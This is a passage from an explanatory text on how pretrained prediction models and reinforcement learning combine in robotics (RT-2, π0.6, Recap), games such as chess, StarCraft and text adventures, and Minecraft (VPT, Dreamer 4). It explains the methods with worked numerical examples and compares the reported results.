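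Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on two existing models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the bin numbers could use those tokens. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so the researchers reassigned the 256 tokens it used least. Each training example consists of a camera image, a question asking what the robot should do to follow an instruction, and the recorded command as the answer. The model is trained on these examples with the ordinary next-token loss, so this is behaviour cloning. Gato had also turned robot commands into tokens, but RT-2 reused a model that had already been trained on a large amount of images and text, and it added no new parameters.

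The researchers kept captions and questions about web images in the training mix so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. When the model controlled a robot, a filter limited its output to valid command tokens. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and could issue only one to three commands a second.

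### What RT-2 got from the web

RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that people operated in an office kitchen over 17 months. It covered seven skills, including picking up an object, moving one object near another, and opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with several systems trained on the same robot data, including RT-1, a transformer with 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining.

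| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion parameters) | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the robot data | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| New objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that use ideas absent from the robot data | 17% | 40% | 60% |

Pretraining made no difference on familiar tasks, but it helped when the robot faced something absent from the kitchen recordings. The instructions in the bottom row included moving an apple to the number 3, a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, and a cup to the Google logo. Some were in Spanish, German or French.

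Random symbols could not have taught a network what Taylor Swift looks like, so the explanation from the running tasks doesn't apply here. A version that used VC-1, a vision network designed for robots and pretrained only on pictures, succeeded on only 11% of these instructions. The content of the web data must therefore account for much of RT-2's lead, but most of that data was images with captions, so the lead comes only partly from text.

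A further experiment varied the pretraining of RT-2 and kept the architecture fixed. The 5-billion-parameter version succeeded in 9% of trials with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings when it started from random weights. It succeeded in 42% when it started from pretrained weights and trained only on robot data, and in 44% when it also trained on web data. The gap between 9% and 44% probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. RT-1, at less than a hundredth of the size, had reached 32% from random weights on the same robot data, so the large network was a poor choice for a dataset that small. The gain from 32% to 44% is a better estimate for the 5-billion-parameter model. With 55 billion parameters, success rose to 63%, which suggests that larger vision-language models help robots more.

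### New instructions without new movements

Web pretraining gave the robot no new movements, and Brohan and colleagues had not expected it to. RT-2 did badly at grasping an object by a particular part, such as its handle. It could not wipe with a towel, fold one or use a tool, because the robot data included no demonstrations of these. After learning to push blocks on a tabletop, the model went to the correct object when the researchers used a pen or a banana instead. But the pen rolled off the table, and the robot pushed the banana too far from its centre of mass to control it.

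In one demonstration, RT-2 had to find an object to use as an improvised hammer. A version that wrote a short plan before each command chose a rock, a sensible answer that web text and pictures could supply. The skill of picking up the rock came from the kitchen data, which did not include the movement needed to hammer with it.

This division is close to what the data-distribution objection predicts. RT-2 learned its concepts from web data and its movements from robot demonstrations, and combined them well enough to follow instructions that appeared in neither. This is useful, but by the earlier reasoning it is only weak evidence that prediction leads to general competence at control.

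### Continuous commands

Bins are a crude way to describe fast, delicate movements, and generating commands token by token is slow. The robotics company Physical Intelligence therefore uses a continuous output as well. Its π0.6 model starts from Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and adds an "action expert", a separate set of 860 million weights that takes the larger network's internal state as input. The action expert produces joint angles and gripper commands in short stretches, at 50 commands a second. The larger network also writes the next sub-task in words, such as picking up the coffee cup, which the action expert uses as input.

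The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Training takes a recorded action $a$, draws random noise $\omega$, and mixes the two in a proportion $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The network $f_\theta$ sees the mixture along with the camera images and the instruction, which $o$ stands for here, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the action:

$$a^{\eta} = \eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega, \qquad L(\theta) = \left\| (\omega - a) - f_\theta(a^{\eta}, o) \right\|^2$$

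To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps. Suppose the right setting for a joint is 0.4 and the noise is −1.0. The difference is −1.4, and subtracting all of it from −1.0 gives 0.4. The random start is useful when the recordings contain several good actions for the same situation. If half of the demonstrators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, a network that predicted the average would send the arm into the cup, whereas flow matching can produce either route.

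During training, the larger network also learns to predict the recorded commands as tokens, much as RT-2 did. The designers prevent the action expert's errors from changing the larger network's weights, so the language and vision abilities depend on token prediction alone. π0.6 is entirely supervised, and its pretraining data include tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

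### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy trained to imitate human operators copies their hesitations and also makes its own mistakes, which the operators never had to correct. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by having the robot practise and then training the model on the results. Its method, Recap, still trains the policy with supervised learning but adds an input indicating whether each recorded action turned out better than expected.

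After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing. A second network, the value function, takes the camera images as input and predicts the return from that point to the end of the attempt. When an attempt is going well, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. This network also learns by supervised prediction, from the returns of earlier attempts.

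The advantage of an action compares what the value function expected with what it expects $N$ steps later, after counting the rewards in between:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + \cdots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 200 steps left. If the estimate is 120 after another 50 steps, the advantage is 200 − 50 − 120 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If a sleeve slips and the estimate is 190 instead, the advantage is −40.

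Recap turns this number into a plain-text label. The model's input contains "Advantage: positive" when the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human operators sometimes correct a mistake by taking over during an attempt, and their actions always get the positive label. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. During use, the label is always positive.

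By Bayes' rule, asking for the positive label changes the policy $\pi$ that produced the data as follows:

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) = \pi(a \mid o) \times \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

Suppose the robot uses two grips equally often, and the first turns out better than expected 80% of the time and the second 20%. When asked for an action with positive advantage, the robot chooses the first grip 80% of the time. It can then practise with this improved policy and train again on the new attempts. If the advantages are exact, the new policy is never worse on average than the old one.

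This is return conditioning with a better label, as the earlier choice between a safe 60 and a 30% chance of 100 shows. Requesting a return of 100 always selected the gamble. If the data contain both choices equally often, the average result is 45, so every safe choice beats the average and gets a positive label, but only the 30% of gambles that succeed do. The new policy takes the safe choice 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, of the time, and 92% after a second round. Luck still affects the labels if they come from single outcomes, but repeated rounds reduce its influence.

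### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested the method on real two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes in a factory setting, and made double espressos with a professional machine. They compared the final model with one that had the same pretraining and then learned each task from demonstrations. On the espresso task and a laundry task with 11 types of clothing, the final model more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except that laundry task.

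Some of the practice included human corrections, which are also new demonstrations. To test practice without them, the researchers had the robot fold T-shirts and shorts for two rounds of 300 attempts, and completions per hour rose by 50%. They also tried to remove a specific fault, folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

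Box assembly improved more slowly. For this task, each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then reached about twice the original rate after the second. In longer demonstrations, one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

A supervised update thus replaced the usual policy gradient. Amin and colleagues also trained the model on the same data with PPO, the online RL algorithm from the Procgen experiments, and the resulting policy performed far worse than Recap on the T-shirt task. This was not an ideal test of PPO, which is designed for fresh data from the current policy, but it does show that conditioned prediction can make good use of mixed data from people and several versions of a policy.

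Unlike behaviour cloning, Recap uses reward to determine the labels and learns from the robot's own attempts, which include mistakes that no operator made. Amin and colleagues therefore describe it as RL, even though both networks learn by prediction. Practice improved performance, which is evidence that demonstrations alone had left considerable room for improvement, despite the enormous amount of data.

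The method also depends on a good starting point. The robot explores only through small random variations in its actions and through human corrections, so it is unlikely to discover a completely new way to fold a shirt. People also had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. RT-2 could not fold a towel in 2023. Two years later a related kind of model was folding shirts, but it first learned to fold from demonstrations, and practice then made it faster and more reliable. The experiments did not vary the web pretraining, so they don't show how much of the improvement since RT-2 came from better vision-language models.

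### Language models as a starting preference for online RL

A language model might also help online RL by suggesting what to try first, even if it is too slow or imprecise to control the body itself. Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) tested this in *LaGO* with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta.

They left Llama 2's weights unchanged and added small networks that convert states and actions into a form it can process, plus an output layer that predicts the next action. These additions learned from expert demonstrations. A separate policy with only about 57,000 parameters then trained with PPO, using a loss with an additional term:

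$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, L_{\text{prior}}$$

The second term grows as the small policy moves away from the language model's preferred actions, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. Reward can still lead the policy to choose other actions.

Liu and colleagues used two simulated settings. In CLEVR-Robot, an agent arranges five balls using 40 possible moves, and in Meta-World, a robot arm handles objects such as doors and drawers. The average success rate rose from 15.1% with plain PPO to 27.2% in CLEVR-Robot, and from 2.7% to 15.2% in Meta-World. The gains varied considerably by type of task.

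| Tasks | CLEVR-Robot, plain PPO | CLEVR-Robot, with Llama 2 | Meta-World, plain PPO | Meta-World, with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the demonstrations | 23.0% | 41.3% | 2.3% | 23.3% |
| New, easier | 13.8% | 14.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| New, harder | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% |

In Meta-World, nearly all of the improvement came on tasks for which the language model had been trained on expert demonstrations. Plain PPO had no access to these, so the comparison mixes the benefit of text pretraining with the benefit of demonstrations. When the language model trained on the demonstrations controlled the arm directly, without RL, it also outperformed both small policies. LaGO therefore looks partly like a way to compress a good imitator into a tiny network.

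One result suggests that the language model itself contributes to the gains. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) in place of Llama 2, the gains shrank, and in some cases the smaller policy did worse than plain PPO. But a larger network may fit demonstrations better for reasons unrelated to its pretraining on text. As with the running tasks, a control pretrained on meaningless data would help to settle this.

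Text adventure games allow a more direct test, because they describe each situation in words and a language model can assess it without demonstrations. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an RL system called UniZero. UniZero learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of each action, and uses it to search possible sequences of actions before each move. The search needs an initial guess about which actions to explore.

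PriorZero takes half of that guess from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The language model first writes a neutral description of the situation and then gives a probability to each available action. For the first move in the search, the system averages the two sources:

$$P(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{world model}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{language model}}(a)$$

Early in training, the world model might give each of 50 possible actions a probability of 2%. If the language model gives 40% to opening a mailbox, averaging the two yields 21%, so the search favors that action about ten times as strongly as it otherwise would. Beyond the first move, the search relies on the world model alone, because the imagined states have no text description for the language model to read. The system also trains the language model with PPO, using the world model's estimates of which actions were good.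 Each cycle has 2,000 training steps for the world model and 200 for the language model.

Xiong and colleagues ran PriorZero and UniZero three times each on four games. In Acorncourt and Omniquest, where rewards are rare, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier. In Detective, UniZero led at first, but PriorZero later overtook it. PriorZero also finished with a higher score in Zork I, a dungeon game that takes more than 300 steps and often has over 50 actions to choose from at each step. When a language model played Detective by itself, its scores stayed low, and fine-tuning it directly with RL did not help much, although these two results come from single runs.

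Here the language model's suggestions came from its pretraining, at least until RL began to adjust them, so this is better evidence than LaGO's that knowledge from text can speed up learning from reward. It is unclear how general that knowledge is. The model may have seen the solution to at least one of the games in training, since Zork dates from around 1980 and walkthroughs are easy to find online.

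## Chess and StarCraft learned from records of play

Zork has some walkthroughs online, but chess has far more recorded play. People played about a billion games on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 alone. A written game is a line of text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and a language model can learn to continue it like any other text. The strategy game StarCraft II also has millions of recorded matches. Researchers can use both games to test how well a model plays when it learns to predict players' actions from plentiful data, and whether it can beat the people it learned from.

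### Chess as text

*A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a Slate Star Codex post from January 2020, describes how Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 to play chess from written games, without giving it a board or the rules. The model played openings well but made mistakes when the game left familiar patterns. In a game against the blog's author, a weak player who rarely plays, it moved its queen to a5, which often puts White's king in check. In this game, White's queen was standing where the king usually is and captured GPT-2's queen.

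In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million games. The model generated games with recognisable openings, and the player with the higher rating won 71% of them. But about 10% of its moves were illegal, and a separate program had to filter them out before people could play against it. Noever and colleagues didn't properly measure its strength, though they noticed it played better early in the game than later.

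In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected it to Lichess and had it continue the written record of each game. To choose a legal move, the model had to work out where every piece stood from the list of moves. It made several thousand moves, all legal, including in positions that had never occurred online, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 couldn't get through a full game without illegal moves.

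### The likely move and the best move

Carlini also tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The sensible reply is to ignore it and develop the pieces, but the model moved its own king out too, which is one of the worst replies available. The move was still a good prediction of human play, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in, as Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did.

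A player who wants to win should choose the move $a$ with the highest value $Q(s,a)$, the chance of winning after that move in position $s$. Apart from a few rules about castling and repeated positions, it doesn't matter how the game reached $s$. A predictor does need the history, because it helps to identify who is playing:

$$P(a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{history})\, P(a \mid s, k)$$

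Here $k$ stands for a kind of player, such as a beginner, a master or someone having a joke.

Carlini tested this with chess puzzles, which are positions with one correct solution. A program found a second series of legal moves that led to the same position but made no sense as play. The model solved half as many puzzles with these moves as the game history.

As an invented example of how the formula could produce that result, suppose that strong players find a solution 90% of the time and weak players 20%. If the real history makes it 80% likely that the players are strong, the model plays the solution 76% of the time. If the strange history lowers that likelihood to 30%, the model plays it 41% of the time. The drop would come from predicting weaker play, even though the model could still find the solution. Carlini suggests that the odd moves may instead make the model lose track of the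 board, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Giving the network different labels avoids this problem. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took only the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. The chess program Stockfish 16, which searches through possible continuations, then provided the labels by evaluating every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one computer about 24 years.

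Stockfish gives its evaluation $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, which a standard formula converts to a winning chance:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn, for example, corresponds to 59%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin for a given position and move. To play, the network evaluates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest. It doesn't look ahead at possible replies.

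The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain that score. The network had learned to handle new positions, much as a language model handles new sentences. Size also helped, since a network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles.

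The network's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. The network also had trouble finishing games it had nearly won. When several moves fell in the top bin, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win, which is a small exception to the claim that the network plays without search.

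Stockfish itself, with the time limit it had for the labels, was clearly stronger. In a tournament among the programs, it was rated 2711 and the network 2299. A lead of $d$ rating points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so Stockfish should score about 91% against the network it taught.

The training was entirely supervised, but the labels came from an enormous amount of search. The network learned to approximate the results of that search with a single evaluation per move. Ruoss and colleagues think this method is unlikely to produce a player much better than the program that supplies the labels. The network became far stronger than most of the people whose games it used, but it was learning from the program's labels, not imitating those people. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later transformer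 that also plays without search and learns from Stockfish's answers.

### Beating the players in the record

A network can also surpass human players by imitating them, with no engine involved. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to continue written Lichess games. They trained each network only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text gave the moves and the result but no ratings, so users could not prompt for strong play by specifying a high rating.

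How well the networks played depended on the sampling temperature $\tau$, a setting that changes how a model picks from its predictions:

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts that people would. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. By the formula above, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000.

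Suppose five players face the same position. Each plays the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A perfect predictor that doesn't know who is playing gives the good move a probability of 40% and each of the five mistakes 12%. At a sampling temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 this rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears 0. Lowering the temperature helps because the players agree on the good move but make different mistakes, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote.

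If all five players make the same mistake, the predictor gives the good move a 40% probability and the mistake 60%. Lowering the temperature toward zero then makes it play the mistake every time, so the method needs players whose errors differ.

Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature is necessary in their idealised setting, where every player is equally likely to have made each recorded choice. Without it, a perfect predictor's average reward is the average of the players' rewards:

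$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the policy of player $i$, $\bar{f}$ is the average of all $k$ policies, and $R$ is the average reward. An average can't exceed its largest member.

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. For the network trained on games by players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning by about two percentage points, but in some positions the estimate rose by more than five. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at an important moment.

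The network that learned from players below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its data varied less, at least in positions common enough to compare. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Better players may share more of their misunderstandings, which a vote can't correct.

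The success of the two weaker networks comes close to being strong evidence against the data hypothesis, but the voting explanation makes it less surprising. Good moves were already common in the data, and each network only had to recognise which moves people would favour in new positions. The vote takes place separately at each move, so no stitching is involved. Zhang and colleagues say that the success comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

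### StarCraft before and after reward

StarCraft II is harder to imitate than chess. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each step offers about $10^{26}$ possible actions, and a typical game contains thousands of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, allows an unusually direct comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning because the same network design learned first from human games and then from reward.

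In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any RL, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 days of RL, it ranked above 99.8%.

The supervised version had an average rating of 3,699. Every player in its data was rated above 3,500, and those in the fine-tuning games were above 6,200, so it played like one of its weaker demonstrators. The vote that helped in chess seems to have helped much less in StarCraft. One likely reason is that a long plan needs many consistent choices, and mixing moves from different players' plans can ruin every plan. The supervised version can also drift into situations its demonstrators avoided.

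During RL, AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played against a growing collection of current and earlier versions of itself, some of which trained to find weaknesses in the main versions. If it had played only against its latest version, it could have cycled through the same strategies without improving overall, since in StarCraft strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

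The human games remained important during RL, which started from the supervised weights, penalised large departures from the supervised policy, and gave extra reward for following build orders taken from human games. In a smaller experiment, RL without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for supervised learning alone and 1,540 for RL that used the human data in all three ways. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration is very unlikely to discover a strategy that requires thousands of coordinated actions.

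*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) later tested how well an agent could learn to play from recordings alone, using 1.4 million games and an improved version of the network. The ratings below come from matches between the agents.

| Agent | How it learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original supervised AlphaStar, one network for all three sides | Behaviour cloning | 1171 |
| Improved network | Behaviour cloning | 1380 |
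| Improved network | Cloning, then fine-tuning on top players' wins | 1485 |
| Best offline agent | Predicting moves and results, then searching during play | 1578 |
| Final AlphaStar | Supervised learning, then online RL | 2968 |

The final AlphaStar had a separate network for each side and used several orders of magnitude more computation, so reward doesn't account for the whole gap. But more recordings of the same kind probably wouldn't have closed it, since training on 10% of the recorded episodes worked almost as well as training on all of them.

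Return conditioning did no better than plain cloning. However, the cloned networks already had a useful label, because they received each player's rating as input during training and the highest rating during play. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the improved clone's win rate against a built-in opponent from 84% to 88%, a small gain consistent with the voting argument. Training only on the best players' games from the start lowered the win rate from 84% to 65%, because so few games remained.

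### Chess without human games

AlphaZero learned chess without the human games that AlphaStar needed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

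AlphaZero's network outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move, a search uses these to explore possible continuations. The search produces new move probabilities $\pi(a)$, which are usually better because they take the opponent's replies into account. Training then moves the network towards the search's probabilities and the actual result $z$. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

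$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

The last term is the log-loss of supervised learning, with the search's probabilities as the target instead of a human move. If the network gives a move 10% and the search raises this to 60%, the network learns to predict 60%, and the next search starts from the network's new prediction. AlphaZero therefore also learns by prediction, but it produces its own training data, which improve as it does.

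AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings by itself during training. This is strong evidence that good chess doesn't require human records. But chess is a favourable case, because its rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear result, which makes millions of practice games easy to generate.

Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. The networks differ in size and design, so small gaps in their results mean little.

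| Network | Source of its training targets | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | Stockfish evaluations | 2299 | Not tested |
| AlphaZero, choosing by predicted result | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by predicted result | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's network did better than the supervised transformer even without search during play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network. BT4 is a transformer that plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. A transformer can therefore reach this level without searching during play whether its training targets come from Stockfish or from self-play, though search helped to produce the targets in both cases.

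### General language models at the chessboard

General language models are still much weaker at chess than these specialised networks. When Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, it got a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the test puzzles. That is respectable for a model trained mainly to predict text, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chess games the text included.

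Later models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reports no language model that has reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at chess, because o3 won an exhibition tournament for language models in 2025. OpenAI trained o3 with RL, but it's unclear how much chess that training included. Models released since the tournament may well play better.

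The weakness may be partly because game records contain moves but rarely the calculation behind them. A model can learn from these records which moves people tend to play, but it has far fewer examples of how a strong player checks a move. This would help explain how an older model that simply continued the move list could play well while the more capable GPT-4 made illegal moves.

Language models can also learn chess from engine evaluations. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model that trained on 54.3 billion chess move values, over three times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used, and combined its predictions with search. Stockfish supplied these values too.

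## Minecraft: imitating video, then learning from reward

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and turn them into tools, and each game starts in a new, randomly generated world. Players have put an enormous amount of video online, but the videos don't show which keys they pressed, unlike a written chess game, which lists every move. Minecraft is also a good place to compare cloning, RL and combinations of the two, because researchers have tried all of them on the same long task, obtaining diamonds.

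To mine a diamond, a player must first chop wood, then make planks and a crafting table, and then build a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 mouse and keyboard actions per second.

RL has trouble even with the first step, chopping a log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacks half the time does this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or less than one in $10^{18}$, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from.

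### Inferring the key presses

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) showed how to imitate players using video that has no record of their actions. The OpenAI team inferred the actions from what happened in the game, while NitroGen later identified them from images of controllers shown on the screen.

Paid players first played Minecraft while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings learned to infer the action at each moment of a video from the frames before and after it. If a block of wood starts to crack, for example, the player must have been attacking it. A policy has to predict the attack before the crack appears, which is harder because it requires guessing what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model therefore needed only about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy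 to reach the same accuracy. It correctly inferred 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not trained on.

The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They removed clips that showed logos or the player's face, or that came from other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every remaining frame with an action. They then trained a policy with 500 million parameters to predict these labels from past frames only, using the usual log-loss.

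The resulting clone could chop trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and occasionally build a crafting table, which was the furthest it got towards a diamond. It built an average of 0.19 tables in an hour of play, while the paid players built 5.44.

Further cloning on videos of the first minutes of a game led the policy to build 2.5 times as many crafting tables but taught it no new skills. When the narrower data was instead recordings of paid players building a simple house, the policy built 213 times as many tables and also learned to make wooden and stone tools. Baker and colleagues repeated the process with smaller amounts of web video, and stone tools appeared only with the full 70,000 hours.

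### What reward added

The team next trained the policy with RL to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent received a reward for each item along the way, with larger rewards for later items, so people had already specified the route. Training took about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 194,000 hours of play.

| Training | Furthest item the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| RL from random weights | An occasional stick from breaking leaves |
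| Cloning web video | Crafting table |
| Cloning web video, then house-building | Stone tools |
| Cloning web video, then RL | Iron ore and a furnace |
| Cloning web video, then early-game video, then RL | Diamond pickaxe |

The last agent in the table made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% of attempts by people with the same goal and time limit. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%. RL therefore took the policy well beyond the average player at making iron pickaxes, but not diamond pickaxes.

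How far RL got depended on the clone it started from. The agent that was cloned from web video and then trained directly with RL never learned to smelt iron. Its training videos included players using furnaces, but the clone so rarely used one that RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Extra cloning on early-game video made the basic skills more reliable, and RL could then learn the later ones.

RL could also erase skills the agent had learned through cloning. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, the agent got no further than crafting tables. It probably forgot how to make a pickaxe while learning to chop wood for reward, before it had ever been rewarded for making one. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty.

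### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned model

RL can find diamonds without learning from human play if the controls are simpler. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first agent to do so. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. However, Dreamer 3 received a list of the items it was carrying and could make a tool with a single command, while a human player has to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. So RL from random weights failed in OpenAI's experiment partly because of the difficult interface and the algorithm.

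*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which an agent has human recordings but can't practise in the game. Its agent, Dreamer 4, used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and learned from 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings, which OpenAI had published.

Its training starts with a world model, a transformer that predicts the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. This model has 2 billion parameters and uses the last 9.6 seconds of play as input. The next stage adds outputs that predict the player's action and whether the player has just completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace. At this point the agent can imitate the player on a requested task.

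RL then takes place entirely inside the world model's predictions. The agent starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the agent chooses again. The added outputs supply a predicted reward and an estimate of the reward still to come. From these, training works out the advantage $A$ of each action and changes the policy $\pi$ to reduce the loss

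$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{A<0}{\text{mean}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{A \ge 0}{\text{mean}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] + 0.3\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{clone}})$$

The middle term is the cloning loss, applied to the agent's own actions when they turned out better than expected. The first term does the reverse for actions that turned out worse than expected. $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the clone, so it serves the same purpose as the penalty in OpenAI's experiment.

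Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with several cloned policies over 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clone, fine-tuned on early-game video | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone trained from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Clone that started from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Clone that started from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
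| Dreamer 4: the same clone after RL in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The bottom two rows isolate the effect of RL, because both agents had the same network and the same recordings. RL made little difference to stone pickaxes, which the clone could already make, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes by more than half. The RL agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, but its lead over the clone, which found none, is very unlikely to be luck. An agent with a true rate of 0.7% would find none in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Mining a diamond was one of the 20 tasks that Hafner and colleagues labelled in the recordings, so the clones had examples to copy but never mined one.

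The three middle rows are tests of transfer. Starting from Gemma 3 raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 11.2%, so knowledge from web text and pictures appears to help. Learning to predict Minecraft video helped more, although Gemma 3 had used far more data and computing power. This suggests that learning to predict images, which Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer did not do, is useful for control.

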